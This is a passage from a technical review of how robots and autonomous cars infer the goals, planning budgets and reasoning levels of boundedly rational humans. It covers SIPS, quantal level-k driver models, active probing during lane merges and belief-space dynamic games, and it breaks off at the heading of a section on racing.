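The softmax observer's scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged. The researchers gave a second version the test paths in advance so that it could concentrate on the relevant states. It scored 80% to 100% and finished ahead of SIPS in all four tasks, although SIPS was ahead in three of them at the halfway point. SIPS is therefore better at inferring goals early and without advance knowledge, but not more accurate in general. The timings come from different computers and programming languages, but SIPS clearly did less work, examining about 2,100 states in the gem task compared with the softmax observer's 250,000.

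The agents that made mistakes in this comparison used the same planning model and settings as SIPS, which favoured SIPS. A smaller test used paths from five people. SIPS ranked the right goal first for 79% of their gem paths and 73% of their block paths. For simulated agents that matched its assumptions, the figures were 73% and 87%.

### Mistaken goals and slips

A neighbour can also make mistakes that a short search doesn't cause. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two of these to the model. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out a random action instead of the one it planned. In the block-spelling task, for instance, an agent that wants to spell "pear" might stack "paer" and then correct it. A softmax observer that sees "paer" favours "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from there.

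Alanqary and colleagues asked people to guess an agent's goal as they watched it make mistakes. Across all the paths, the full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average guesses of 18 people in the gem task and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block task. The softmax model's correlations were lower in both tasks. But it did slightly better than the full model when the gem agents only slipped, and it also did well on planning mistakes in the block task. The researchers suggest that those mistakes looked like slips because they took only one or two moves to undo. An explicit model of planning is most useful when mistakes take longer to undo.

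The experiments measured agreement with human observers, using agent paths that the researchers had designed. The results show how people interpret mistakes, but not how often people make each kind.

### Inferring the budget along with the goal

SIPS draws the budget at random in order to find the goal, whereas *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a way to learn the budget itself. The paper describes an agent that goes for an orange star when the orange and blue stars are both easy to find. If finding the orange star takes a harder search, the agent goes for the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A limited budget explains this change, whereas the softmax rule predicts the same choice in both cases because each route has the same value in both.

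In their model, the probability that an agent takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ_B P(B | group) · P(a | s, R, B)

where B is the budget, R is the reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and the group might be players of similar skill. The model then looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable.

The doorway example shows how the two inferences interact. Suppose 20% of neighbours have an urgent delivery, which makes waiting worth −12 to them, and half of all neighbours have a budget of one reasoning step and half have a budget of two. An ordinary neighbour waits after one step and goes after two. An urgent neighbour goes with either budget. If the robot sees its neighbour go, the chance that the neighbour is urgent rises from 20% to 33% and the chance that it reasoned two steps rises from 50% to 83%, because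 either could explain the move.

Trying every budget would normally mean running the planner many times. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. A search that runs for 100 steps also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets, so comparing them all takes no longer than running the planner once with the largest budget.

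The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model's estimates of β did not differ significantly between the agents, so they could not be used to infer how far each agent had searched. This was an ideal case because the method was given the agents' way of searching and evaluating positions.

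### Budgets in conversation and chess

The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it. A literal speaker uses a word that fits the colour, while a speaker who reasons further considers how the listener would interpret the word and might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better match for "purple". The budget was the number of times the speaker repeated this reasoning. Jacob and colleagues inferred that speakers went beyond literal description only in the hardest rounds. The least successful pairs appeared to be entirely literal, while the better ones mixed literal description with further reasoning.

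These budgets didn't improve predictions. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and softmax did so 83.9% of the time. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the model scored 82.7% and softmax 83.5%. A purely literal model scored 83.3%.

For chess, the budget was the number of positions that a Monte Carlo tree search evaluated before choosing a move. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions and suggest moves, then inferred budgets from roughly 75,000 moves. The inferred budgets were larger for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated people without searching. The best existing method, which varied how widely the search explored, predicted 43.8%.

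The trends are more informative than the small gain in accuracy, but they don't show that stronger players search more. The model used the same network to evaluate positions for every group, so if strong players judge positions better at a glance, it can only represent this as a larger budget. The time limits are better evidence because they restrict thinking directly, although different players may prefer different formats. The chess experiment also assumed that players wanted to win, so it tested the inference of budgets but not the joint inference of budgets and goals.

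### Agent models written on demand

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote the task's rules and possible goals by hand, but a robot in an unfamiliar building could not rely on someone having done this. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce the rules and goals from written instructions and images. An extended version of SIPS then inferred the agent's goal. If the instructions included a rule that keys were reusable, for example, the system revised its guess about which gem the agent was trying to get.

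Its inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.74 to 0.79 across five versions of the gem task. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered directly, did about as well in four versions, but its correlation was 0.52 when keys were reusable. The system is more flexible than the original SIPS about the rules of a task, but it works only in simple grid worlds. It also replaces the random search budget with softmax choice, so it may be worse at recognising a failed plan.

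Other work automates different parts of the process. *AutoToM* (2025) chooses which mental states to include in the agent model and adjusts the choice as it goes. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intentions as short programs and still treats planning as limited, both in the order of the steps and in the movements. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write programs that could have produced an agent's behaviour, then weighs them using Bayesian inference. This method leaves out goals and beliefs, and it improved prediction accuracy by up to 50%.

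### Separating goals from planning errors

Leaving out goals also avoids a fundamental difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never reveal what an agent wants. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces that same policy, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour can't rule out any goal.

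Some of these pairs are absurd. The agent might want nothing and still follow π. It might be perfectly rational and want only to do what π prescribes. Or it might have the opposite of its apparent goals and a planner that always picks the worst option. At the doorway, a neighbour that goes when it knows the robot will wait might value going at 4 and waiting at 0 and choose the better option, or it might value going at −4 and choose the worse one.

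Scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can turn any pair into its policy, and then the policy into one of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length. A sensible pair also has to specify which actions count as mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes its program longer.

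Reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the predicted actions unchanged in every situation, so a robot that only has to avoid collisions can use either description. A robot meant to help the agent needs the correct description, because it should hold the door under one and block it under the other.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can predict an agent's actions well without inferring its rewards accurately enough to help it. One neural network learned an agent's planner and rewards together, without assuming the agent was competent. It predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions in new mazes, but a helper pursuing the rewards it inferred would have earned only 3% of the possible total. A network that started from the assumption of competence predicted 64% of the actions, and a helper pursuing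 its inferred rewards would have earned 89%.

### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that observation cannot supply, such as which behaviour counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. SIPS and the budget models build in strong assumptions of this kind by specifying the search procedure and leaving only its length and goal unknown.

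Mistakes can even help an observer infer what an agent wants, if the observer makes the right assumption about how the agent errs. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent is near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent backs away whichever reward it prefers, so the observer can't learn its preference from that move. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

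Shah and colleagues tested how little an observer could assume about how an agent plans. They simulated 12 agents, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, and measured how much reward the observer would earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred. The observer earned 67% of the maximum on average when it assumed the agent was optimal, and 80% when it assumed softmax noise. When it learned how the agent planned, it earned 86% if it started from the assumption that the agent was close to optimal, and 90% if it already knew the agent's goals in some tasks.

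However, all four methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner earned 98%, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known goals. For a short-sighted agent without noise, the exact planner earned 88% and the network 81%, even though the exact planner wrongly assumed that the agent was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

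### Varied tasks

Watching the same agent in different situations can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour in one of them. In the doorway example, a neighbour that always reasons two steps will go every time, and so will an urgent one. However often the robot watches this, the chance that its neighbour is urgent stays at 33%. Now suppose the neighbour sees the robot already moving through when it arrives. An ordinary neighbour will wait, because waiting is worth 1 to it and colliding −10. An urgent one will go, because waiting is worth −12 to it and colliding −10. The robot can then tell which kind of neighbour it has from a single observation, but if the neighbour is urgent, they will collide.

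Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured how much the choice of task affects an observer's ability to infer how far an agent plans. Their simulated agents, which planned one, two or three steps ahead, paid to reveal rewards in a branching tree and then chose a path through it. In a tree two levels deep, the observer identified the planning horizon 33% of the time, no better than chance. It succeeded 69% of the time with five levels and 72% with six. A robot that has seen a neighbour only in easy situations may therefore have learned almost nothing about how far the neighbour plans.

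This reply still depends on the agent planning in the same way each time. Shah and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for variations of one task but doubtful across different tasks, where people may use different shortcuts. Adding more tasks also cannot rule out the reversed pair, which fits all of them.

### Response times

How long someone takes to choose can show how strongly they prefer an option, which the choice alone does not show. In a common model of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it builds faster when one option is much better than the other, so quick choices indicate strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this idea to learn how strongly people prefer one option to another.

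*Time will tell* (2018) proves that response times can often reveal preferences without any assumption about how the noise in people's choices is distributed. They can even reveal a preference between two options that a person never compared, if the person compared each with a third. To infer this preference when someone chooses the third option 80% of the time, the observer should use the time within which they made the fastest quarter of those choices, not the average time.

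The method replaces an assumption about noise with one about speed, and it is less suited to systematic errors. An agent that opens the wrong door without hesitating appears to strongly prefer what is behind that door. A pause is also ambiguous, because a nurse who stops at the doorway may find going and waiting almost equally good, or she may be using a larger computational budget to work out what the robot will do.

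## A car changing lanes: inferring how deeply and how reliably drivers reason

Unlike the agents in the key-and-gem mazes, who took no notice of the observer, a driver in the next lane chooses the next move partly in response to the car that wants to merge. The car therefore has to infer how the driver reasons while the two are negotiating, and it can choose movements that different drivers would respond to differently. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that does this. It estimates the driver's reasoning level and the rationality parameter β.

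### Building drivers level by level

The quantal level-k model combines level-k reasoning with the softmax rule. Above level 0, a driver at level k chooses action a in situation s with probability

P_k(a | s) = exp(β · Q_k(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_k(s, a′))

Here Q_k(s, a) is the total reward the driver expects from taking action a now and the best actions afterwards, if the other driver behaves like a level k − 1 driver.

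Tian and colleagues' level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver expects others to do this, so it drives cautiously, and a level-2 driver drives aggressively because it expects that caution. The planner considers no level above 2 and allows β to be 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

The computer works out these policies before the car sets off. It divides the positions and speeds of both cars into 345,600 possible situations. It then uses value iteration to find the value of each situation to a level-1 driver, who assumes the other driver follows the level-0 policy. Value iteration starts with a guess for each value and repeatedly replaces it with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers, until the values stop changing. The softmax rule turns these values into a level-1 policy for each β. The computer then repeats the procedure for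 level 2, with a level-1 driver as the opponent.

In simulated merges with β = 1, the results resembled those at the doorway. A level-1 and a level-2 driver merged smoothly. Two level-1 drivers each tried to yield and got stuck, and two level-2 drivers could collide.

### Updating the belief about a driver

In the car's POMDP, the positions and speeds are visible and the driver's level and β are hidden. After each move a, the car updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

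b′(k, β) ∝ b(k, β) · P(a | s, k, β)

The planner assumes that the driver's level and β stay the same throughout the merge.

The doorway example shows how much a single move can reveal about a neighbour. Suppose the neighbour is at level 1 or 2 and has a β of 0.1 or 1, with all four types equally likely. For simplicity, assume a level-2 neighbour is sure that a level-1 agent waits.

| Type | Chance that it goes | Belief before | Belief if it goes | Belief if it waits |
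|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, β = 0.1 | 41% | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.297 |
| Level 1, β = 1 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.491 |
| Level 2, β = 0.1 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.203 |
| Level 2, β = 1 | 98% | 0.25 | 0.485 | 0.009 |

If the neighbour goes, the probability that it is at level 2 rises from 0.50 to about 0.78. Nearly all of this increase comes from ruling out the reliable level-1 neighbour. The two types with β = 0.1 remain hard to tell apart, because each goes about half the time.

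The robot learns almost nothing about β from the move, since the probability that β is 1 stays at 0.50. The robot can learn β only from how consistently the neighbour behaves. If it meets the same neighbour in the same situation and the neighbour goes again, the probability that β is 1 rises to 0.65.

If the neighbour waits, the robot becomes 79% sure that the neighbour is at level 1, but still estimates a 27% chance that it will go next time. At almost exactly this probability, going and waiting are equally good for the robot, so it has little reason to prefer either, even though it is fairly confident of the neighbour's level. If the neighbour waits again, the chance falls to 18% and the robot should go.

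In the full model, a driver also assumes that the other driver has the same β. A level-2 neighbour with β = 0.1 then expects level-1 agents to go 41% of the time, and because this makes going risky, the neighbour goes only 45% of the time. The two unreliable types now behave almost identically, and seeing the neighbour go raises the probability that it is level 2 to 0.76.

### Searching under a limit on collision risk

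Solving the POMDP in full takes too long on the road, so Tian and colleagues' planner searches for a fixed sequence of eight actions covering the next four seconds. The car carries out the first action, observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again.

The planner runs Monte Carlo tree search over these sequences. In each simulated future, it samples the driver's response according to the current belief, updates the belief within the simulation and adds up the rewards. At the end of the four seconds, it estimates the value of the situation from the policies it computed in advance, assuming the car will then reason one level deeper than the driver.

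The search is an anytime algorithm, so the car can act on the best option found so far when time runs out. A laptop recomputed the car's plan eight times a second.

Tian and colleagues set a limit on the risk of collision. A penalty for collisions would let the planner trade some risk for a quicker merge. The search discards any action after which the predicted probability of the cars overlapping is 1/160 or more, which keeps the total over eight steps within 5%. If every action breaks the limit, the car takes the one that breaks it least.

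The limit can be much stricter than the payoffs. At the doorway, it would let the robot go only if the neighbour's chance of going was below 5%. Starting from the four equally likely types, the robot would have to see the neighbour wait six times, compared with twice if it considered only the payoffs. A 5% risk would still be far too high for ordinary traffic, and the calculated risk is only as accurate as the driver model.

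Planning a fixed sequence has another drawback, which is that it gives the car no reason to gather information. A plan to "edge forward, then go" cannot include "but stop if the driver speeds up". Replanning lets the car react later, but the search does not count this benefit when it chooses the first action. Tian and colleagues therefore added a reward for the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is:

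information gain = H(b) − Σ P(o | b, a) · H(b after observing o)

The weight on this reward grows with the car's uncertainty, so the car probes an unfamiliar driver more than one it has already identified.

### Simulated merges and ten drivers

Tian and colleagues tested three planners on merging into a lane occupied by another car. They compared the planner with a version that lacked the information reward and with one that assumed the other driver would always accommodate the merging car.

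With a cautious level-1 driver alongside, the full planner nudged the car towards the lane and merged once the driver gave way. Without the information reward, the car took longer because it had to wait for evidence. With an aggressive level-2 driver coming from behind, the full planner nudged the car towards the lane, inferred that the driver would not yield and backed off, while the planner that assumed the driver would make room began a dangerous merge. The full planner had the shortest average merging time over 50 simulations of each scenario.

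The researchers then ran 100 simulations for each combination of level and β. Both planners that inferred the driver's type avoided collisions and deadlocks in more than 95% of them. The planner that expected accommodation did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers, and it did worse with level-1 drivers as β fell. Probing made merges faster, but most of the safety improvement came from inferring the driver's type and limiting risk, which the passive planner also did. The simulated drivers followed the same model the planner uses, so these results show how well it works when its assumptions are correct.

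In a further test, ten people drove the other car in a simulator, three times with each planner. The two planners that inferred types were again safer than the third. The full planner earned less reward in the first few steps, while it was probing, but then finished the merge more effectively. It classified about 60% of the participants as level 1, and most of them had an estimated β of 0.8. Nobody could check these labels, because a real driver has no known level to compare them with.

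### Nudging in to test a driver

The idea of probing a driver came from earlier work at Berkeley. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a car that tests whether a driver is attentive. They added an information reward to the car's ordinary driving reward, so that it chooses movements that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to differently.

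At a doorway, the robot's movement affects what it can learn about its neighbour's level. If the robot has visibly stopped, the neighbour earns 4 by going and 0 by waiting, whatever its level, so the robot learns nothing about the level by watching. If the robot instead approaches as though it might go, level-1 and level-2 neighbours have reason to behave differently.

Sadigh and colleagues tested three such movements: nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver and inching into an intersection. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In all three situations, the probing car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only observed. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

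A nudge is most dangerous with the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because they may not react. The driving reward discouraged collisions while the car probed. When the other driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply or backed out of the intersection.

The driver model treats distracted drivers as caring less about collisions. In the study, distracted drivers had the same reason to avoid a crash as before but were not watching. Either kind of driver would react weakly to a nudge, but sounding the horn would help only with a driver who is not watching. The model also assumes that drivers know the car's next few movements in advance and respond to them, which leaves out drivers who are trying to influence the car.

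Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that probing might change the driver, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept it. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) examines a related problem, which is what a car's own movements reveal about it. In its model, a level-2 driver chooses a path partly for what the other driver will infer from it. Even drivers who don't want to communicate reveal their preferences through their speed and position. A nudge meant to test how another driver responds may therefore look like a decision to merge.

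### Probing only as much as it helps

The right weight for an information reward depends on what the information is for. In the first doorway example, watching the neighbour approach raised the robot's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.0, so it was worth sacrificing up to 0.5 for that information. Watching also reduced the robot's uncertainty by an average of 0.28 bits. With a weight of 1 per bit, the robot would sacrifice at most 0.28 and might miss a useful probe. With a weight of 5, it would sacrifice up to 1.4 and might lose more by probing than it gained. If the neighbour's type made no difference to the robot's best action, any sacrifice would be a waste.

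*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses a form of dual control, in which an action both pursues the goal and reduces uncertainty. Explicit dual control adds a weighted reward for information. Hu and Fisac's method is implicit and needs no such weight, because it calculates how the car would act on what it learned. The car therefore probes only as far as probing improves expected performance.

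The planner builds a tree of possible futures. For the first few steps, the tree branches according to the driver's possible hidden states and responses, and the planner updates its belief along each branch. This lets it choose a different action on each branch, such as merging where the driver yields and braking where the driver doesn't. After those steps, the planner stops branching and no longer accounts for what it could learn from new observations, which keeps the tree small enough to solve approximately.

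Hu and Fisac simulated a car overtaking a driver who might be distracted and might prefer either lane, with 100 trials for each setting of each planner. Both dual-control planners kept collision rates low, but the explicit one consistently scored worse on the driving objective. The implicit planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials even at its least cautious setting. That rate is still high, though lower than for the planners that did not probe.

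Planning took an average of 0.48 seconds for each 0.2-second step, about the same as the explicit method. It took 4 seconds with two other drivers and a pedestrian. The version tested was too slow to run in real time on a car. Tian and colleagues' planner was fast enough because it planned a fixed sequence and used a weight chosen by hand.

### Lane changes in denser traffic

In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) moved the quantal level-k approach to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. The car models at most two nearby vehicles as reasoning drivers and assumes the rest keep a constant speed. One of its actions is to move half a metre towards the target lane without fully entering it.

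When the one other vehicle followed the quantal level-k model, the car assigned a probability above 50% to that vehicle's true level in 85% to 87.5% of runs with the information reward and about 81% of runs without it. Guessing between the two possible levels would be right half the time. Increasing the search time from half a second to two seconds made no consistent difference.

The other vehicles in the lane-changing test did not follow the model. They kept a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and in half the runs they also yielded when the car came close. The comparison planner used a neural network to predict the other vehicles' paths and did not try to influence them. Each cell gives the average time to merge, the collision rate and the rate of failing to merge in time.

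| Other vehicles | With information reward | Without it | Path-predicting planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 s, 2%, 0% | 7.0 s, 6%, 4% | 20.1 s, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 7.5 s, 4%, 2% | 9.0 s, 12%, 8% | 24.7 s, 2%, 0% |
| 6 | 10.2 s, 8%, 6% | 12.6 s, 12%, 10% | 31.5 s, 4%, 16% |

Probing shortened the merge and reduced collisions compared with the same planner without it. The path-predicting planner took about three times as long but always had fewer collisions. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so with six vehicles the difference is between four collisions and two. Dai and colleagues left out the limit on collision risk and suggest that adding it could help.

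The other vehicles did not reason about the car, so they had no true reasoning level. A label such as "level 1" worked because it grouped vehicles that yielded, whatever the reason. This grouping is enough for a lane change, but it does not confirm that the model describes how drivers think, and the traffic contained no human drivers.

### Recorded merges

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) studied real traffic in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*. They used 45 recorded merges in which one driver had to move into an occupied lane. From 30 of them, they learned how much drivers in each position valued progress, comfort and safety, while inferring each driver's level. They then tried to reproduce the other 15.

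| Driver model | Average distance from the real paths | Correct prediction of who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.9 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.4 | 73% |
| Fixed leader and follower | 24.0 | 60% |

In one test merge, both drivers accelerated, then the driver in the target lane slowed and the other moved in. The model that inferred levels reproduced this. The model with every driver at level 1 instead had both hang back until the end of the lane forced one to merge. This supports including level-2 drivers, although the test set has only 15 merges, so 93% and 73% correspond to 14 and 11 merges.

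The result does not separate a driver's level from what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, and the better predictions don't resolve it. A driver who hangs back may expect others to be aggressive, or may care more about safety. When the researchers fixed everyone at level 1, the learned rewards shifted towards safety and comfort. When they inferred levels, they found that drivers who already had the lane put more weight on progress and comfort. They considered this plausible because such drivers tend to leave safety to the driver who is merging.

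A driver's level may also change during a merge. At the start of some recorded merges, both drivers seemed to compete briefly for the higher level in order to dominate. The method applied to these recordings, like the lane-changing planners, assumes that a driver's level stays constant throughout a merge.

### How much depends on level 0

Every higher level responds to the one below, so the choice of level-0 driver affects them all. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, note that this choice can vary with the application. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) uses a level-0 driver that assumes everyone else will yield. This driver is aggressive, like the one that sees only stationary obstacles, so a level-1 driver still has reason to be cautious.

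Assuming that level-0 drivers are timid would swap the behaviours expected of level-1 and level-2 drivers. If level-0 agents at the doorway always wait, level-1 agents tend to go and level-2 agents tend to wait. With the same four equally likely types, and with level-2 neighbours certain that level-1 agents go, seeing the neighbour go lowers the probability that it is level 2 from 0.50 to 0.14 instead of raising it to 0.78.

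However, the robot's predicted chance that the neighbour will go again hardly changes, from 74% to 76%. A planner can therefore predict well with a questionable level-0 driver, provided that its types cover the ways people behave and the situation stays similar. But a finding such as "60% of drivers are level 1" is meaningless without the level-0 rule used to define the levels.

A more serious challenge is that equilibrium may describe drivers better. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared several models with recorded driving at a busy urban intersection. A pure Nash equilibrium with softmax errors in the choice of manoeuvre fit best, ahead of softmax models at levels 0 and 1. Equilibrium predicted poorly in laboratory games, but the players there lacked the traffic rules and years of practice that help drivers at an intersection settle who goes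 first.

The comparison left out level 2, which the recorded merges suggest is important. A level-1 driver yielding to a level-2 driver produces the same movements as a pure equilibrium. The two explanations differ most when coordination fails, because a level-based model predicts which pairs of drivers will get stuck or collide, while an equilibrium model has to treat these cases as errors. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) stops at level 1, leaving deeper reasoning to equilibrium models and citing diminishing returns from higher levels in other fields.

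### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) argues that β varies with how much danger drivers sense, and learns a separate value for each distance from the point where the vehicles' paths cross. If so, a car that estimated β from far away would have to revise its estimate as the two vehicles approached each other.

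Other studies have reproduced probing in simulated ramp merges. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car accelerated after about two seconds to see how the nearest driver would respond. It merged ahead of that driver if they were conservative, but let an aggressive driver pass and merged ahead of a more conservative one further back.

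A car may need to probe only briefly. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) switches between planners and uses the computationally demanding dual-control planner only when the car needs to probe. In one ramp merge, the car used that planner for 8.6% of the process. A short acceleration showed that the other driver would yield, and the car then merged in front using simpler planners. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a similar case, where the car accelerated after 0.8 seconds and inferred that the other driver was cautious. Probing worked in these chosen cases, but they don't show how often real drivers would respond as predicted.

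*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) refines the types. It maintains a belief about the driver's intent and, for each intent, about several ways the driver might move, since two drivers with the same intent can behave differently. *ReWAM* (2026) keeps the levels of reasoning but learns each level's responses from expert driving, with a neural network that also predicts how the scene will develop. It uses a limited number of levels because solving for an equilibrium among all the vehicles would take too long.

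Level-k drivers can also serve as test traffic for automated cars. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, built a traffic simulator from them and used it to test two control policies. The results of such tests depend on the mix of driver levels. At the doorway, a robot that always goes would rarely collide with reliable level-1 neighbours but would collide with nearly every reliable level-2 neighbour, so its crash rate would depend mostly on how many level-2 neighbours the tester included. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, suggests estimating the mix from recorded traffic. This would require a level-0 driver that suits everyday driving and a way to distinguish a driver's level from their preferences.

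## A blind partner and a racing rival: planning around what the neighbour can see

Two people in the same position can act differently because only one of them has seen an obstacle. Suppose the robot is already moving through the doorway when a nurse walks up. If she sees it, she waits. If she is reading a chart and thinks the doorway is clear, she walks through. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, so a better estimate of her reasoning level or her β would not help the robot predict whether she will wait.

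Some pedestrian models use head direction to estimate what a person has seen. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020), a survey, treats a pedestrian who faces the vehicle as likely to have noticed it, and warns that one who has not noticed it may step into the road. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* combines head direction with the distances to the car and the kerb to predict whether a pedestrian will stop. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) also models whether the driver is aware of the pedestrian. Besides predicting, a planner can choose movements that change what it and its neighbours will see.

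### Forecasting uncertainty

*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) presents a planner that does this. The planner represents each belief as a Gaussian distribution. The mean is the best estimate of the agents' positions and speeds, and the covariance matrix describes how uncertain that estimate is. On a map, the belief about a position looks like an ellipse around the estimate.

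An extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, updates the belief in two steps. It moves the estimate forward according to the agents' actions, which usually enlarges the ellipse because motion is never exact. It then corrects the estimate with a new measurement, which shrinks the ellipse. For a single coordinate, the variance after the measurement is

new variance = P · R / (P + R)

where P is the variance before the measurement and R is the variance of the sensor's error. Suppose a robot knows its neighbour's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A measurement in good light, with an error of 0.5 metres, reduces this to 0.45 metres. A measurement in poor light, with an error of 2 metres, reduces it only to 0.89 metres.

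The formula does not use the measured position, so the planner can forecast how certain it will be along a route before taking any measurements there. If the sensor works better in some places than in others, the forecast depends on where both agents go. A robot can therefore plan to pass through a well-lit area, or to make its neighbour pass through one.

### Solving the game backwards

The planner looks for a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its expected cost by making a small change to its own policy. It works as follows:

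1. Guess every agent's actions up to the planning horizon and simulate the beliefs that would result.
2. Start at the last step and work backwards. At each step, approximate each agent's remaining cost by a quadratic function of the beliefs and of everyone's actions.
3. Solve the quadratic game at that step to get a policy for every agent.
4. Simulate forwards with the new policies. Keep them if every agent's cost has improved, and otherwise try again with smaller changes.
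5. Repeat until the costs stop changing.

A quadratic game is easy to solve because each agent's best action satisfies a linear equation. Suppose two robots approach the doorway at speeds x and y. Each would prefer a speed of 1, and the risk of meeting adds xy to both costs, so the first robot's cost is (x − 1)² + xy. Its best speed is then 1 − y/2, and its neighbour's is 1 − x/2. Solving these equations gives both robots a speed of 2/3. Iterated best response, which the drone planner used, would approach the same speed through the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on.

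In the full planner, the equations also include the difference between the actual and forecast beliefs. The solution therefore specifies how the robot should adjust if events differ from the forecast, and predicts how its neighbours will adjust.

Each iteration solves one game per time step, so its run time is linear in the horizon. A planner that builds a tree of possible observations has a run time exponential in the horizon, because the tree branches at every step. Run time grows faster with the number of agents than with the horizon. If N agents have n state variables each, their joint covariance matrix has (Nn)² entries. The slowest calculation multiplies matrices with about that many rows and columns, which takes on the order of (Nn)⁶ operations, and the planner repeats it for each agent. Over l steps, this comes to l · N⁷ · n⁶, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the run time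 by 128.

All three of the paper's applications had two agents. In the racing task, the planner took an average of 0.11 seconds to converge from scratch and could update an existing plan more than 100 times a second.

### Surveillance and a blind partner

In the surveillance task, one robot has to know another's position in a partly lit area as accurately as possible at the end of the plan. The other robot has no destination and only tries to keep its speed and avoid a collision. The first robot uses this collision avoidance to push it into the light. When the planner ignored the effect of light on future uncertainty, the first robot had no reason to interfere.

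In the second task, a guide uses an elastic leash to lead a blind agent to a goal. The blind agent cannot navigate and only tries to limit its effort and acceleration. The guide tries to minimise both the blind agent's final distance from the goal and the uncertainty about its final position, so it makes a detour past two light sources instead of going straight to the goal.

Schwarting and colleagues illustrated both tasks with planned paths but gave no success rates. The blind agent was a simulated mass on a spring, so the task does not show how a blind person would respond to being led this way.

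### The racing rival

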